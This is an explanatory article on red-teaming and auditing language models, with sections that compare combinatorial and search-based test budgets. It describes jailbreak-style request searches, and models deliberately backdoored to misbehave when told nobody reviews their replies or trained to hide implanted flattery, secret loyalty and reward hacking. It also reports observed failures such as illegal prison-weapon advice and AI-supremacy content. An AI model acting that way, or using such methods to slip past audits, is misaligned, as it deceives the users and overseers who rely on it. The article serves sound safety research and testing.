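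They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the generator better at drawing offensive replies. In the most successful version, more than 40% of the questions worked, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The generator kept producing questions like "If you were invisible, what would you do?" because they tended to work, so the 40% is probably one discovery counted many times. Penalising the generator for straying from its original style kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them worked.

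### Repeats, odd wording and new departures

Suppose a team uses this loop to find cases where the railway assistant offers a refund larger than the fare. The scorer checks only for this error. The table gives invented scores for three requests.

| Request | Reply | Rule-breaking score | Novelty of wording | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A near copy of an earlier success | Promises double the fare | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
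| The same demand as a sea shanty | Promises double the fare | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| A question about a harp on the replacement bus | Sells the harp a child ticket | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the score counts only rule-breaking, the near copy ranks first and the search repeats a known violation. Adding a reward for novelty puts the sea shanty first, but it only produces the old departure in odd wording. The harp question is the only one that reveals a new departure, and it ranks last both times because neither score measures whether a departure is new.

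Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added this kind of novelty reward in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. One part compares a request's word sequences with those of all earlier requests, and another compares their meanings, using lists of numbers that a language model computes for each sentence. Both parts depend only on the requests. The generator produced more varied requests than earlier methods, and with two of the target models it also drew more toxic replies, perhaps because it kept trying new kinds of request after finding one that worked.

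The researchers then tried LLaMA2-7b-chat, whose developers had measured a 0% toxicity rate on an existing test. Their generator, a tiny model by current standards, found 196 requests whose replies the scorer rated as toxic. But in the four exchanges that Hong and colleagues chose as examples, the replies are polite and simply wrong. When asked what a child can do for a parent, for example, the model said that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the scorer gave this reply an 85% chance of being toxic. Such replies are unexpected, but they are not really the kind of departure the team was looking for.

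*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses a grid to keep its prompts varied. One side might list categories of risk, such as fraud, and the other might list styles of attack, such as role-play. Each cell holds one prompt. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the program picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and keeps the better of the new prompt and the one already there. Of a hundred fraud prompts in one style, the grid would keep only one, so they couldn't crowd out the other categories.

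The grid covers pairs of factor values, much as a covering array does, and the search tries to find a prompt that works for each pair. But people fix the categories in advance, so the grid has no cell for the harp question if nobody listed luggage.

### Investigators that start from the behaviour

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) give an investigator model a description of a behaviour and train it to write prompts that produce that behaviour in the target model.

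Finding a prompt that produces a given reply is harder than getting a reply to a given prompt, so the researchers first collect ordinary prompts and the target's replies. They train the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply, then train it further to prefer prompts that make the wanted reply more likely. At this stage, some investigators learned to write little except "repeat after me" followed by the wanted text.

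To get past this, the researchers train a series of investigators and penalise each one for writing what the earlier ones would have written:

reward = log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives the wanted reply y to the prompt x, q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would write x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The figures below are invented.

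| | "Repeat after me" | A new strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target gives the wanted reply | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance that earlier investigators write this prompt | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Reward with no penalty | −0.11 | −1.61 |
| Reward with λ = 0.5 | 1.05 | 5.30 |

With the penalty, the new strategy scores higher even though it works much less often. One strategy the investigators found begins with a heading or summary that leads naturally to the wanted text. The investigators succeeded every time on a set of harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B, and they drew false statements 85% of the time in a separate test. These strategies are new ways to elicit behaviours that people had already named, so the method finds unfamiliar inputs more readily than unfamiliar departures.

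Transluce's later work uses more natural requests. In a 2025 project, trained agents wrote realistic prompts, and models encouraged self-harm in response to some that seemed ordinary, according to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) reports more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour from six open models, found using two kinds of search. One uses access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other writes and tests prompts in bulk.

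One model, Inkling, answered a question about cleaning grout and then made a sexual advance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, a surprising response that breaks few safety rules. The researchers repeated the prompts to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, and the rates ranged from 1% of replies to nearly all.

### Searching for kinds of request

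Real users may never send a chatbot a particular prompt word for word, even if it sounds natural. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, therefore search for categories of request, each defined by a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many different requests in a category produce bad replies, a user who writes another one is likely to get a bad reply too.

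The researchers collected 1.4 million requests from public data sets to keep the search close to what people type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each request with ten attributes of its tone, style, content and formatting. The researchers then trained two copies of a small open model on the results, one to write categories and the other to write requests that fit a given category.

A third model scores how badly a reply breaks a particular principle. The category's score is the average over k requests:

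R(c) = (1/k) × Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a request from category c, yᵢ is the target's reply, and r is the scorer's rating of the pair. The researchers used 16 requests per category. For the railway assistant, they might take "The query is in Latin. The query asks about luggage", write 16 such requests, and average the 16 ratings.

One of two methods for finding high-scoring categories, Category-Level RL (CRL), uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes categories. It does not train the model that writes requests, so nothing pushes individual requests towards strange wording. The reward was the score of the worst of the 16 replies rather than their average score, because this led to categories with higher averages.

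Query-Category Iteration (QCI) doesn't retrain anything. It repeats these steps:

1. Keep the five highest-scoring requests found so far.
2. Ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet what they have in common, and make its list of attributes the new category.
3. Write requests that fit various subsets of those attributes, plus some from random categories.
4. Score the replies and update the top five.

Each round uses 240 requests. If the category has five attributes, each subset size from one to five gets 40 requests, and the other 40 come from random categories. If an attribute makes no difference, requests without it can score just as highly, and it should eventually drop out of the description. A single search tends to settle on whatever it finds first, so the researchers ran 15 searches at once.

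### Scores against random sampling

The researchers took 12 principles from a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Under these principles, the assistant shouldn't be abusive, sexist or racist, or discriminate on religious grounds. It shouldn't support illegal activity, unethical behaviour, cruelty or conspiracy theories. It shouldn't advocate AI supremacy or seek power through self-preservation, and it shouldn't claim to have a body or a life history.

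They looked for violations in seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may fail in other cases.

The comparison with random sampling covered four of the models on three principles, and Llama on all 12. Each method could send 102,400 requests to the target. At 16 requests per category, random sampling could try 6,400 categories. The table shows the score of the best category each method found, averaged over three runs.

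| Principle | Target | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | Llama | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| | Gemma | 1.88 | 11.4 | 9.88 |
| | Qwen | 1.52 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| | GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | Llama | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| | Gemma | −2.26 | 2.15 | 0.41 |
| | Qwen | −2.73 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | Llama | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
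| | Gemma | −1.62 | 2.26 | 2.66 |
| | Qwen | −1.29 | 2.22 | 4.14 |
| | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling every time. CRL usually did slightly better on the first two principles and QCI on the third, but several of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. QCI was better when the budget was small.

The scores have no natural unit and are comparable only within one principle. Rahn and colleagues trained the scorer on pairs of exchanges, using a formula in which an exchange that scores d points higher has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of being the worse of the two. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73% probability, and the smallest gap in the table between random sampling and either algorithm, 2.67 points, to about 94%. The searches therefore found categories that the scorer rates as clearly worse, but the scores don't measure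 what share of the replies broke the principle.

### Filtering out requests for bad behaviour

The comparison also let the algorithms find any request that drew a bad reply, including requests that asked for one. Many of the categories they found this way looked like attempts to jailbreak the model. To find failures that would surprise an ordinary user, Rahn and colleagues added a filter:

- if f(x) ≥ τ, the exchange keeps its score r(x, y);
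- if f(x) < τ, it gets the minimum score, however bad the reply was.

Here f(x) is another model's rating of how innocent the request is, and τ is a threshold the researchers choose. Suppose the minimum score is −10 and all 16 replies in a category score 3. If four of the requests fail the filter, their replies score −10 instead, and the category's average drops from 3 to −0.25. This penalty steers the search towards categories in which nearly every request is innocent.

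With the filter on, the search found that GPT-4.1-Mini gave illegal advice when asked for a list of prison survival items with brief descriptions. Its suggestions included an improvised blade, a homemade lockpick and homemade alcohol. Another reply in the same category instead recommended mental resilience and trustworthy relationships.

Llama-3.1-8B failed on requests that were in Chinese, asked for a timeline of future technology, mentioned advanced technologies, and looked hundreds or thousands of years ahead. In one reply, AI becomes humanity's ruler in the 24th century. Rahn and colleagues report that such content is far more likely when a question about future technology is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list, which makes this a good example of an interaction failure.

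Both cases involve judgements that the filter and the scorer can't settle. Someone might reasonably expect "prison survival tools" to lead to an answer about weapons, and a stricter threshold might have excluded the phrase. The principle forbids advocating rule by machines, and predicting it is not quite the same.

### A bad category may be a tiny one

The search shows how badly a model does on a category of requests, but it doesn't measure the category's share of traffic, and the number of failures in use depends on both. Each added attribute makes a category narrower. Claude 3.5 Haiku complained about migrants when asked in Russian for a set number of points about the disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' experiences. The public data sets could give a rough idea of how common such requests are, but users of a free research tool may want different things from a railway's customers,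 so a team needs its own logs to measure the share.

The average score can also steer the search away from common failures. If one in 1,000 requests in a category fails, a sample of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of including a failure, so the category will usually look harmless even if it covers much of the traffic.

### AuditBench and the value of more prompts

The systems described so far look for violations of written rules. An auditing agent has a vaguer task. It talks to a model, decides what to try next, and reports anything that seems wrong. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2025, describes three such agents. In one example, an agent found that a model recommended bottled water too often.

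To find out how well such agents work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, made-up citations and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers implanted them by training the models on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour.

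The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and, depending on the experiment, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if at least one was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 audits of each model. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
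| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of the same three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

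The three tricks did not help until a second model supplied many different prompts for them. An agent working alone apparently tries too few different prompts. The researchers also found that even when a tool produced good evidence, the agent sometimes ignored it, mistook it for noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess.

Petri did poorly on average, but its results varied by behaviour. The extra summaries raised the number of audits in which the agent detected a tendency to defer to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for a bias towards animal welfare. Many of the 106 standard instructions Petri started from concern high-stakes sabotage, so they did little to prompt it to bring up animals.

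The result also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With a helper, text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits on models trained with documents. On models trained with conversations, the gains from all three tools were modest, and they largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. If a real model learned its unwanted behaviour from examples of behaviour, the results for conversation-trained models may be the better guide.

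Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, because an agent could succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones. In a real audit, somebody would have to check all ten.

### What the auditor reads beforehand

An auditor's findings also depend on what it has read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* in October 2026, using Petri. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and any software tools, and tries to draw out a behaviour. Other models then score the conversation from 1 to 10.

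The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. They ran about 20 audits for each auditor-target pair in each condition. Some auditors received nothing extra, some could browse a real codebase for inspiration, and some could read transcripts of the target taking a related test.

The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to finish an impossible programming task. With the codebase, average scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without the codebase. Transcripts raised the scores of all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

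The targets were the same throughout, so a team could have reported the same model as fairly safe or fairly prone to cheating depending on what it gave the auditor. It isn't clear which report would be more accurate. The codebase made the scenarios more realistic in the two pairs where scores fell, so the lower scores might better reflect ordinary use. But the codebase might also have kept the auditor from finding a better kind of scenario by limiting it to one.

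The auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a clear explanation of what cheating on an impossible task looks like. Slater and colleagues had expected transcripts to help by showing the auditor the target's habits, but most of the increase remained when they supplied only the abstract of the paper that introduced the related test. In a follow-up that described reward hacking differently, the transcripts had no effect.

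The other two behaviours, going along with harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad idea, showed no consistent effect. In the first of these experiments, a safety system blocked many of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to act as the auditor, but only when it didn't have the codebase. The researchers had to leave those pairs out of the analysis. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other, so small differences between two Petri scores are weak evidence.

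### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

All of these methods have to find an input that sets off the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that doesn't need one. The researchers finetune a model, which means training it further, on examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small, randomly chosen share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it more easily than one that doesn't.

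They compare the result with ordinary finetuning, in which all those numbers can change:

R = (behaviour score with a fraction p trainable) / (behaviour score with everything trainable)

A value near 1 means the small change was enough for the model to learn the behaviour, while a value near 0 means the model needed more trainable numbers. The choice of p matters because no model learns the behaviour with too few trainable numbers, and every model learns it with too many. The researchers therefore compare the target with other models, or the suspected behaviour with behaviours they have no reason to expect.

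The first experiment used five purpose-built models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, then stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models behaved well under the same instructions. Ten standard prompting attacks, none of which used the trigger, failed to distinguish the two groups.

The researchers then finetuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behaviour, again without the trigger. When 5% of the parameters were trainable, each model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control.

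They also tried the method on a behaviour that nobody had implanted. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. At 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The finetuning therefore picked out the same behaviour as a large prompt search, without using any of the prompts the search had found.

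A third test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, but the result is harder to interpret. The post *Your model organisms might be fried* reports that the Qwen versions of these models can have side effects from training. One of them used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before training. (The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions.) The original Qwen3-14B had none of this training, so part of the difference could come from side effects instead of the hidden behaviour. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because its controls had similar training.

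Limited-parameter finetuning needs access to the model's weights, or a service that allows this kind of training. It also needs examples of the behaviour, so somebody has to suspect the behaviour first, although related examples were enough in the AuditBench test. A positive result doesn't show which requests would trigger the behaviour or how common they are. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The best value of p ranged from 3–10% for most of the implanted behaviours to 10–50% for laziness. An auditor who tried many values could easily pick the one that looked most suspicious.

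### Scorers that the search exploits

Any scorer makes some mistakes, and a search tends to find them. When real violations are rare, most of the first high scores may be false alarms, and the generator then learns to write requests that produce more of them. The scorer's error rate on ordinary replies is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on the replies that the search selects.

In the work on WeirdChat, an early scorer for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues found that searches often exploit such errors, especially when the real behaviour is hard to produce. They had people label what the search had found, and had a language model revise the scoring rules where those labels differed from the scorer's. They repeated this until the labels matched consistently.

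A team can also have a different judge check the final results, as long as that judge never rewards the search. This removes some false findings, but it can't recover departures that the original scorer rated as harmless, because the search moved away from them. In the railway example, the harp's child ticket would never reach the second judge.

### Requests the generator would never think of

A generator rarely produces text to which it assigns a low probability. Perez and colleagues warn that their generator's biases limit the variety of its tests, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach topics that rarely came up. Generating more questions helps only up to a point. If a category generator produces some category once in a million attempts, 6,400 attempts have about a 0.6% chance of producing it. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because it can reward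 only outputs the generator has already produced.

Most of these systems also penalise unnatural text or train the generator on real conversations. Without such limits, a search can fill up with gibberish that no user would type. But the limits tend to keep the search near the requests that the generator has seen most often, so it is unlikely to produce something as unusual as a Latin question about a harp on a replacement bus.

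The helper models in AuditBench and the test abstract in Slater and colleagues' study both widened what an auditor tried. A person can also widen the search by adding a few strange requests to the starting examples, or by giving the generator combinations from a factor list and asking it to write a request for each. But any hint steers the auditor towards what it mentions. The agent that read Petri's summaries got better at noticing deference and worse at noticing the bias towards animal welfare, which it had usually found without them.

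## Choosing a method for a fixed test budget

Covering arrays, fuzzers and model-guided searches all draw on the same budget of model calls, judging and reading time. In two research projects from 2026, researchers gave several methods equal budgets and compared the results. A different method did best in each. The researchers could run every combination on their list in one project, but the other had millions of combinations.

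### Running all 400 combinations

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about photographs. They took 1,500 questions from three public collections and altered the photograph, the wording, or both.

There were five ways to alter the photograph: blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. There were also five ways to alter the question: typing errors, neighbouring keys, look-alike characters (as in badly scanned text), spacing and punctuation, and capital letters. Each change came in four strengths, which gave 20 altered photographs and 20 altered questions, or 400 combinations. With the 40 single changes and the original, each photograph and question pair had 441 versions.

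Wan and Wang ran all of these on four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and collected about 2.6 million answers. An answer passed if it agreed with a reference answer and was as short as the instructions required. A program accepted exact matches, and a small language model judged the rest.

For each model, they then kept only the questions it answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes. Any failure among the 400 combinations was therefore an interaction failure. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained look-alike characters. With both changes, it answered "Brown".

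| Model | Questions that passed every single-change test | Share of these that failed at least one combination | Share of joint tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.42% |

The last two columns differ because one counts questions and the other counts tests. Qwen2.5-VL's 540 questions had 400 joint tests each, for a total of 216,000, and 1,111 of those tests failed. The failures came from 155 questions, an average of about seven each. A question with seven failures still passes 393 of its 400 tests, so 29% of the questions can be affected while only about 0.5% of the tests fail.

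If the same number of failures had been spread randomly across the tests, about 87% of the questions would have had at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. The actual share is much lower because the failures cluster on certain questions.

With 400 tests per question, a judge that wrongly failed one correct answer in 1,000 would make about 33% of unaffected questions look affected. But such errors would seldom hit the same question twice. Wan and Wang calculated that if failures were independent and still affected the same share of questions, Qwen2.5-VL would fail two or more combinations on only 4.6% of questions, but it did so on 21.9%. Their repeat runs and manual review also supported most of the failures.

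### Finding a failure in 25 tests

Few teams can afford 400 tests per question. Suppose a question fails under two of the 400 combinations and the team tries 25 at random. The chance that the first failing combination is not among the 25 is 375/400. If it isn't, the chance that the second is also missing is 374/399. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (375/400) × (374/399) ≈ 0.12.

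The team would need 311 random tests to raise this to 95%. Questions with more failing combinations are easier to catch:

| Failing combinations out of 400 | Chance that 25 random tests include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 7 | 37% |
| 40 | 93% |

These figures assume that a failing combination fails every time and that the judge notices.

Because Wan and Wang had the result of every combination, they could replay any shorter test plan and see exactly which affected questions it missed. They compared several ways to choose 25 tests per question:

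- **Random choice** gives every combination the same chance.
- **A pairwise covering array** treats the type and strength of each change as four separate factors. Twenty-five tests are enough to include every pair of values. The researchers averaged the results of 64 different arrays.
- **Strongest changes first** starts with the combinations in which both changes are at full strength.
- **An order learned from other models** counts how often each combination failed on the other three models and starts with the worst. The counts came from different photographs, so the order could not benefit from having seen the test questions.

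The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Model | Random | Covering array | Strongest first | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Random choice did better than the two-failure example suggests. Many affected questions had more than two failing combinations, and the researchers skipped combinations that repeated an earlier input. (A typing-error step can leave a short question unchanged.)

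The covering arrays did better than random choice but much worse than the other two methods. Each combination sets a value for all four factors, and an array that covers every pair of values includes only 25 of the 400 combinations. Many of its tests also use weak changes. On every model, even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than the strongest-first order.

Testing only full-strength changes misses some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 full-strength combinations, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed some other combination. For Qwen2.5-VL, more than half of these missed questions failed when the text change was one step weaker. The researchers generated each strength separately, so a strong setting might misspell a different word from a weak one, or darken a photograph that the weak one had brightened.

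The learned order was most useful when the test budget was smallest. With ten tests per question, it found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. By 200 tests, the methods gave similar results. The order transfers because different models tend to struggle with the same combinations. For instance, blur with neighbouring-key errors had the highest failure rate on both Qwen models. For BLIP-2, the improvement over strongest-first was small enough to be due to chance.

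The learned order saves calls only if somebody has already run the earlier tests on other models. Checking 300 questions on a new model took about 10,000 to 13,000 calls, most of them for the original and single-change tests. Collecting the other models' results from scratch would have added 327,000 to 420,000 calls. By the same accounting, running every combination on the 300 questions would take roughly 15,000 to 38,000 calls. It therefore makes sense to use other models' results if a team already has them, but not to collect them for one new model.

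All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment doesn't show whether an order learned from small models works on a much larger one. But Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, also found interaction failures in two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at rates of 122 to 194 per 1,000 joint tests. These rates are not comparable with Wan and Wang's, because the two studies changed the images and questions in different ways.

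### Searching among millions of combinations

Nobody can run every input combination on a chatbot to see which failures each method missed. One in-car assistant in *STELLAR* (January 2026) had 13 factors and about 11.7 million combinations, so the researchers could only compare the failures that each method found.

The evolutionary search starts with 20 random combinations of factor values. A language model writes a request for each, the system under test replies, and a judge scores the reply. The program favours the combinations with the worst scores, swaps values between them and changes a few at random. For example, a request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and one for a German bar rated 5 could lead to a request for an Italian bar rated 5.

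The researchers compared this with random choice and with tests based on 4-way combinations. In the safety tests, which sent harmful requests to six language models, they included ASTRAL, the tool that covers every combination of its own three factors. Two further tests used in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, one built on public data and one developed by BMW. Each method had two hours in the safety tests and three in the navigation tests, and the researchers ran everything six times.

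Search produced more failures than the other methods in every setting. In the safety tests, its share of failing replies ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B, averaging 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. In the navigation tests, its failure rate ranged from 24% to 39%, about 2.5 times the rates of the other methods.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, made a fair number of mistakes. Its F1 score was 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that are correct with the share of real failures that it flags. If both shares were 79%, about one flag in five would be false. The navigation score is less certain because it is based on only 30 conversations, rated by ten people at BMW.

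Some of the search's advantage could come from these mistakes. In the safety tests, GPT-4o mini supplied both the scores that guided the search and the final verdicts, so the search, unlike random testing, could have drifted towards replies that the model wrongly marked as failures. These mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference, at least for navigation, where a BMW expert reviewed the types of failure and considered them all realistic.

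### More failures but fewer kinds

A search that keeps returning to one weakness can produce hundreds of failures but teach developers about only that weakness. To measure variety, *STELLAR* pools the failures from all methods and uses a program to group similar ones. The table shows the share of groups in which each method found at least one failure during the safety tests.

| Model | Random | 4-way tests | Search | ASTRAL |
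|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 89% | 89% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% | 82% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 88% | 79% | 65% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 91% | 91% | 86% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% | 78% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 96% | 96% | 98% | 93% |

On the first four models, 4-way and random tests reached more groups than search did, even though search found more failures and so had more chances to reach each group. On GPT-5-Chat, search reached more groups than either. It also reached the most groups in the navigation tests for GPT-5-Chat in the public-data assistant, with 96%, compared with 88% for 4-way tests and 87% for random tests.

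That lead on the stronger model may have come mainly from the larger number of failures. A follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), drew equal-sized samples of failures from each method before counting the groups. In the public-data assistant running on GPT-5, search then reached 81%, compared with 87% for 4-way tests and 88% for random ones. The models and time limits were not identical, so this isn't an exact repeat.

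The follow-up also tested a search that rewards variety. It stores earlier failures and favours requests whose wording differs from theirs. It also regularly replaces requests that don't cause failures with new random ones, choosing those furthest from the stored set. The next table gives the number of failures in two hours, averaged from the published figures for each model, followed by the share of groups reached in equal-sized samples.

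| System | Plain search | Search for variety | 4-way tests | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of six models | 207 (50%) | 120 (58%) | 83 (61%) | 77 (65%) |
| Navigation, public data | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 48 (85%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 122 (94%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car controls, open version | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 57 (28%) | 25 (54%) |

Search for variety is a reasonable compromise. It found more failures than random choice in all four rows, and its average variety across all the systems was the same as random choice's, at 78%. Plain search averaged 72% and 4-way tests averaged 73%.

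The equal-sized samples show how many kinds of problem a developer would see after reading, say, 50 failures from each method. This matters most when reading time is the main limit. If a program can sort the failures easily, the total number of kinds found in two hours matters more. Plain search does better on that measure because it produces more failures.

The results also depend on the system. On BMW's car-control assistant, search had a significant advantage with only one of the three models. On the open version, 4-way tests found more than twice as many failures as random choice, but in the equal-sized samples they reached only about half as many groups. So covering many input combinations doesn't guarantee finding many kinds of failure.

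Sorokin (2024) reported a similar weakness in searches that optimise several scores at once. On an automated parking system and a classifier of handwritten digits, these searches covered the failing inputs no better than choosing inputs at random. *STELLAR* uses one of the algorithms tested, NSGA-II. Such searches are good at moving towards the worst scores, but a tester who wants to map every region where the system fails needs to test other inputs too.

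Covering arrays can work well when the factors match the faults well. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency brake in simulation, using similar numbers of tests for each method. Arrays that covered every triple of factor values found every type of fault in all the experiments, while search and random choice did not. The factors, such as the number of vehicles and pedestrians, came from published crash-test protocols, so the researchers started with a better list than most chatbot testers have.

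### Where to start

The best starting point depends on what the team already has:

| What the team has | Where to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results from earlier versions or similar models | The combinations that failed most often | Misses weaknesses that are new |
| A scorer that agrees well with people | A search that rewards variety | Can exploit the scorer's mistakes |
| Only a list of factors | A covering array, or the strongest changes if the values have a natural order | Misses factors that aren't on the list |
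| None of these | A random sample of ordinary requests, which people read | Finds rare failures slowly |

A team with several of these should start with past results, because reusing them takes none of the test budget. For the railway assistant, it could calculate the failure rate of each combination of task, language and attachment in the previous version, then test the new version on the combinations with the highest rates first. It should trust a 20% failure rate more if it comes from 20 failures in 100 tries than if it comes from one failure in five.

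Results from earlier the same day can also guide the choice of tests. Duan and colleagues first tested each altered image and each altered question alone, then combined the ones that had passed. In the same number of joint tests, they found 14% to 27% more interaction failures than with the same pairing method without this rule. A combination that includes a change the model already fails on can rarely reveal an interaction failure, so leaving it until last frees tests for other combinations. A team that has to run the single-change tests anyway gets this benefit without running extra tests.

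Before relying on a search, the team should have people label some replies, including both ordinary ones and ones that an early search selected, and compare the labels with the scorer's verdicts. No F1 score marks the point where a search becomes worthwhile. With a score near 0.7 or 0.8, as in *STELLAR*, a search can still be useful if people read what it finds, but the team shouldn't report the number of flags as the number of failures.

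If the scorer is poor, a covering array can be more practical because it can be small enough for people to judge every reply. Covering all pairs of the railway assistant's factors takes at least 120 tests, and one person could read that many replies in a day or two. A two-hour search in the follow-up study ran about 900 tests.

When values run from mild to severe, as blur and spelling mistakes do, Wan and Wang's results suggest changing this plan to test the strongest combinations first, then some weaker ones. This doesn't help with languages or tasks, which have no order of severity. For those factors, an array at least ensures that the team doesn't overlook a pair.

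A team with no factor list, past results or reliable scorer will learn most from a few hundred ordinary requests. If it has no logs, staff who answer customers' questions can write some requests. Reading the replies helps the team see which factors seem to matter and what a scorer would need to detect, and it can then use a method higher in the table. Klück and colleagues suggest that random testing may be enough early in a system's development, when failures are easy to find. They think search may suit continuing development, and combinatorial tests may suit the final assessment.

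### Dividing 1,000 tests

These methods work better together than alone. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) combined two steps to test self-driving software. It first chose general driving situations that covered as many combinations of conditions as possible, then turned each into several specific ones by picking a suitable map and varying details such as the positions of other road users. In these tests, the software sometimes couldn't make a simple right turn.

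A team could split 1,000 tests of the railway assistant in a similar way. The team has a factor list and a scorer that is right most of the time, but no past results.

| Tests | Use |
|---|---|
| 150 | Ordinary requests from the logs, with every reply read by a person |
| 130 | A covering array of all pairs, with every reply read by a person |
| 400 | A search for variety, starting from the worst replies so far |
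| 200 | Repeats of suspicious or especially harmful combinations, with new wording |
| 120 | Held back until the other results are in |

The proportions are a judgement, and neither research project tested this kind of split. The order matters more than the proportions because the first 280 replies give the team examples for checking the scorer before the search depends on it. They also give the search a broader starting point than 20 random combinations. If the scorer is unreliable, the team can cancel the search and use its 400 tests for a larger array or more ordinary requests.

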